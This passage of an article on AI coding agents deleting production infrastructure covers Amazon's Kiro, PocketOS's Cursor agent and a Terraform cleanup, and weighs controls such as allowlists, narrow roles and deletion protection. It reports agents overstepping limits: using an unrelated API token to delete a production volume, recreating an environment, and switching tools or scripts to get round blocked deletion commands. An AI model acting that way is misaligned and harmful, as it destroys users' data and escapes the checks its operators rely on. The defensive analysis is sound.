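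The second case is less well documented, and Amazon disputes the press account. GeekWire describes both versions. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

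Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. Neither account includes the task, the exact commands or the recovery steps.

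The Financial Times mostly describes how the agent chose to delete the environment, while Amazon mostly explains why the deletion was possible. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but calls its involvement a coincidence. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had operator-level permissions and AWS didn't yet require peer review.

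Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorization before acting by default, as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. That default doesn't establish what happened in December, because users can configure which actions Kiro may take, and an engineer could have approved the deletion.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI tools, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon, so only the December interruption to AWS is undisputed.

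### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) at Railway, the hosting company.

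The agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. The agent used `curl` to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a production volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't verified this. The answer is weak evidence of the agent's reasoning, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive `git` commands, which Crane treats as a safeguard that the agent ignored. But the rule doesn't mention storage volumes, so read literally, it has the same weakness as a flag blocklist with a missing entry.

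The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

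### Four controls applied to the failures

Would a verb allowlist, a flag blocklist, a narrower role or protection on the resource have prevented these losses? The answers below are inferences from the published accounts, because nobody has replayed the incidents with these controls in place. Each answer assumes that the operator had set up that one control, and no others, before the agent started.

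| Control | DataTalks.Club | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb allowlist | Only if it excluded `destroy`, which suited the cleanup | Perhaps, if the command had a deleting verb | No, if it covered only Railway's command-line tool |
| Flag blocklist | Perhaps, if Grigorev had then read Terraform's list of deletions | Probably not | No |
| Narrower role | Yes | Yes, on Amazon's own explanation | Only if the token excluded production |
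| Protection on the resource | Yes for the database, less surely for the rest | Probably, if it blocked deletion of the environment | The deletion would have been reversible |

An allowlist for building a website might contain `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`, and would then have refused `destroy`. But by 11 p.m. Grigorev had asked for deletions, so `destroy` was a reasonable verb for removing duplicates that Terraform had created. He saw the command and agreed with it, so he would probably have added it to the list if a refusal had held up the cleanup. Leaving out `destroy` also doesn't prevent every deletion, because `apply` removes resources that are no longer in the configuration.

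The command's text couldn't show that the target had changed. A better check would inspect the plan that Terraform prepares, which names the resources it would delete:

```
PROTECTED = {course database, course network}

check(plan):
    if plan deletes anything in PROTECTED:  refuse
    otherwise:                              run this exact plan
```

The last line matters because someone could replace the state file between the check and the run. If Terraform then made a new plan, it could delete resources that the check never examined.

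According to Grigorev's timeline, the destructive command used Terraform's auto-approve option, which skips the confirmation prompt. A flag blocklist could have blocked that option. Terraform would then have listed the resources it was about to delete and waited for confirmation. Grigorev had noticed the suspiciously long list an hour earlier, so he might have noticed his database in this one. The prompt wouldn't have helped if he had let the agent answer it or had approved the deletion out of fatigue.

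For Amazon, the first two rows depend on which commands ran, and neither account includes them. An allowlist that left out delete verbs would have refused an explicit deletion, but it might have allowed an update, and some deployment tools replace an environment as part of an update. Nothing in either account suggests that a particular flag mattered.

At PocketOS, an allowlist of `railway` subcommands would not have applied, because the agent called Railway's API through `curl`. A check on every shell command could have refused `curl`, but would have missed the same request sent from a script. A flag blocklist wouldn't have helped either, because the command's flags only set up an ordinary authenticated web request. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which the body of a request names the operation, so a check would have had to parse the query to recognise the deletion.

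Grigorev makes a similar argument in his interview with Rootly. He recalls a Twitter post about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. In his own, similar case, Claude ran into trouble deleting resources with `aws` and switched to another tool.

### What a narrower role would have needed to exclude

A role limited to AI Shipping Labs would have protected the course platform. It might also have prevented the problem earlier, because the duplicates were copies of the course platform's infrastructure and AWS could have refused to create them during the first `terraform apply`. Grigorev would then have had an error to investigate and few or no duplicates to delete.

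Such a role would have been harder to write because the two sites shared a network and a Terraform setup, which Grigorev had chosen to save a few dollars. The agent would have needed permission to attach the new site to the network but not to delete the network. The role would also have had to be the only AWS identity the agent could use on that laptop.

Amazon's explanation supports the same answer for Kiro. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. If the misconfigured role permitted the deletion, a correctly configured one would have blocked it.

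Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that this token covered the whole account but narrower ones existed. Railway offers tokens for one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

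Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right. Crane is wrong that tokens can't be limited by environment, and a token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, not by which operations they permit. The only finer permissions he mentions belong to OAuth, through which users authorize third-party applications. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, even a project token for that environment would probably have allowed `volumeDelete` there.

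The agent's assigned permissions didn't matter much once it found this token, so an operator who narrows a role also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. Railway now recommends its hosted tool server, which uses a browser login and short-lived tokens instead of a token on disk. Abdelwahab claims the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that claim is too strong for an agent that still has a shell and an old token.

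### Deletion protection and separate backups

Deletion protection blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the protection off. Grigorev has since enabled it for the database in AWS and added a Terraform setting that prevents Terraform from destroying the database. The AWS setting would have saved the data, but other parts of the platform could still have been deleted. The Terraform setting would probably have made Terraform reject the whole plan, because the plan included destroying the database.

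Grigorev notes that someone can still disable these protections from the command line. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle might do so as part of the cleanup. The protections hold only if the agent's role also lacks permission to change the database's settings and the agent cannot edit the Terraform configuration without review.

Railway had a different kind of protection, a *soft delete*, which schedules a deletion and lets the user undo it for 48 hours. It applied to deletions from the dashboard but not to those sent through the API, so scripts and agents could delete a volume at once. Another customer lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that `volumeDelete` had no grace period.

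After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the backups themselves. With that delay in place, the agent's request would still have taken the database offline. But Crane, who contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, could have undone the deletion that afternoon instead of waiting more than 30 hours without knowing whether recovery was possible.

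Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message. He lists typing the volume's name as an option, but an agent can look up the name and type it.

A backup limits the loss from a deletion to whatever changed since the last backup that survived. At DataTalks.Club, the 2 a.m. snapshot was about 21 hours old when the database was deleted. PocketOS had backups newer than the three-month-old one, but Crane couldn't reach them after the deletion. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as a data-centre failure, whether or not a customer configures any.

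Both companies got their data back from copies they couldn't see or restore themselves. Those copies probably survived because the companies' credentials couldn't reach them. A customer can get similar protection by storing backups in another account and giving the agent no credentials for it. Grigorev exports his backups to S3, outside the Terraform setup, and keeps previous versions of each file. But they are in the same AWS account, so an agent with full permissions there could still delete them.

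He also tests his backups. Every night at about 3 a.m., an automated job creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. The job then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy. The job needs its own role with narrow permissions because it could delete the wrong database.

### Agents or permissions

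The case for treating these failures as ordinary permission errors is fairly strong. In all three, an identity had more access than the task required, and a tired engineer could have run any of the commands. Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. He says he relied on it too much, ignored its advice and left the database too easy to delete.

But Grigorev also says that he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand, because he would have known what unpacking the old state file and then running `destroy` would do. Working with the agent, he approved the `destroy` without noticing that the old state file had been unpacked. Claude had performed both actions, so both were in its context, but it didn't connect them.

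Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the Kiro error, but objects that an agent made it. Abdelwahab argues more specifically that agents work faster than people, take more steps, and act in ways less closely tied to what the user asked for. He adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. This fits the PocketOS case, but Abdelwahab gives no measurements, and Railway had an interest in directing attention to the agent.

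Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it sells such tools and gave no error rates. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents linked recent failures of its retail website to AI tools. Four serious incidents had occurred in one week, including one that lasted six hours. Amazon disputes that account, and the failures don't appear to have come from infrastructure commands, so they are little help in estimating how often agents delete the wrong resource.

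Part of the disagreement comes from treating two rates as one. The expected number of damaging mistakes in a year is

n · p · q,

where n is the number of commands, p the chance that a command is a destructive mistake, and q the chance that the permissions let such a mistake through. Suppose, with invented figures, that people and agents both make one such mistake in 100,000 commands and that nothing blocks it. An engineer who runs 50 commands on each of 250 working days would cause one about every eight years. An agent that runs 1,000 commands a day over the same period would cause two or three a year.

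Agents could therefore cause far more damage than people even if Amazon is right that they are no more error-prone per command. Better permissions reduce q for both, but the same gap in a role does more damage when an agent uses it. Measuring p would require counting the destructive mistakes that people and agents make when doing similar work with the same permissions, and none of the three organisations has published such a count.

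Their remedies reflect different views of the cause. Amazon began requiring peer review for production access, and Railway made API deletions reversible for every caller. Grigorev stopped letting the agent run Terraform, and he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He still uses agents for other work because they save time.
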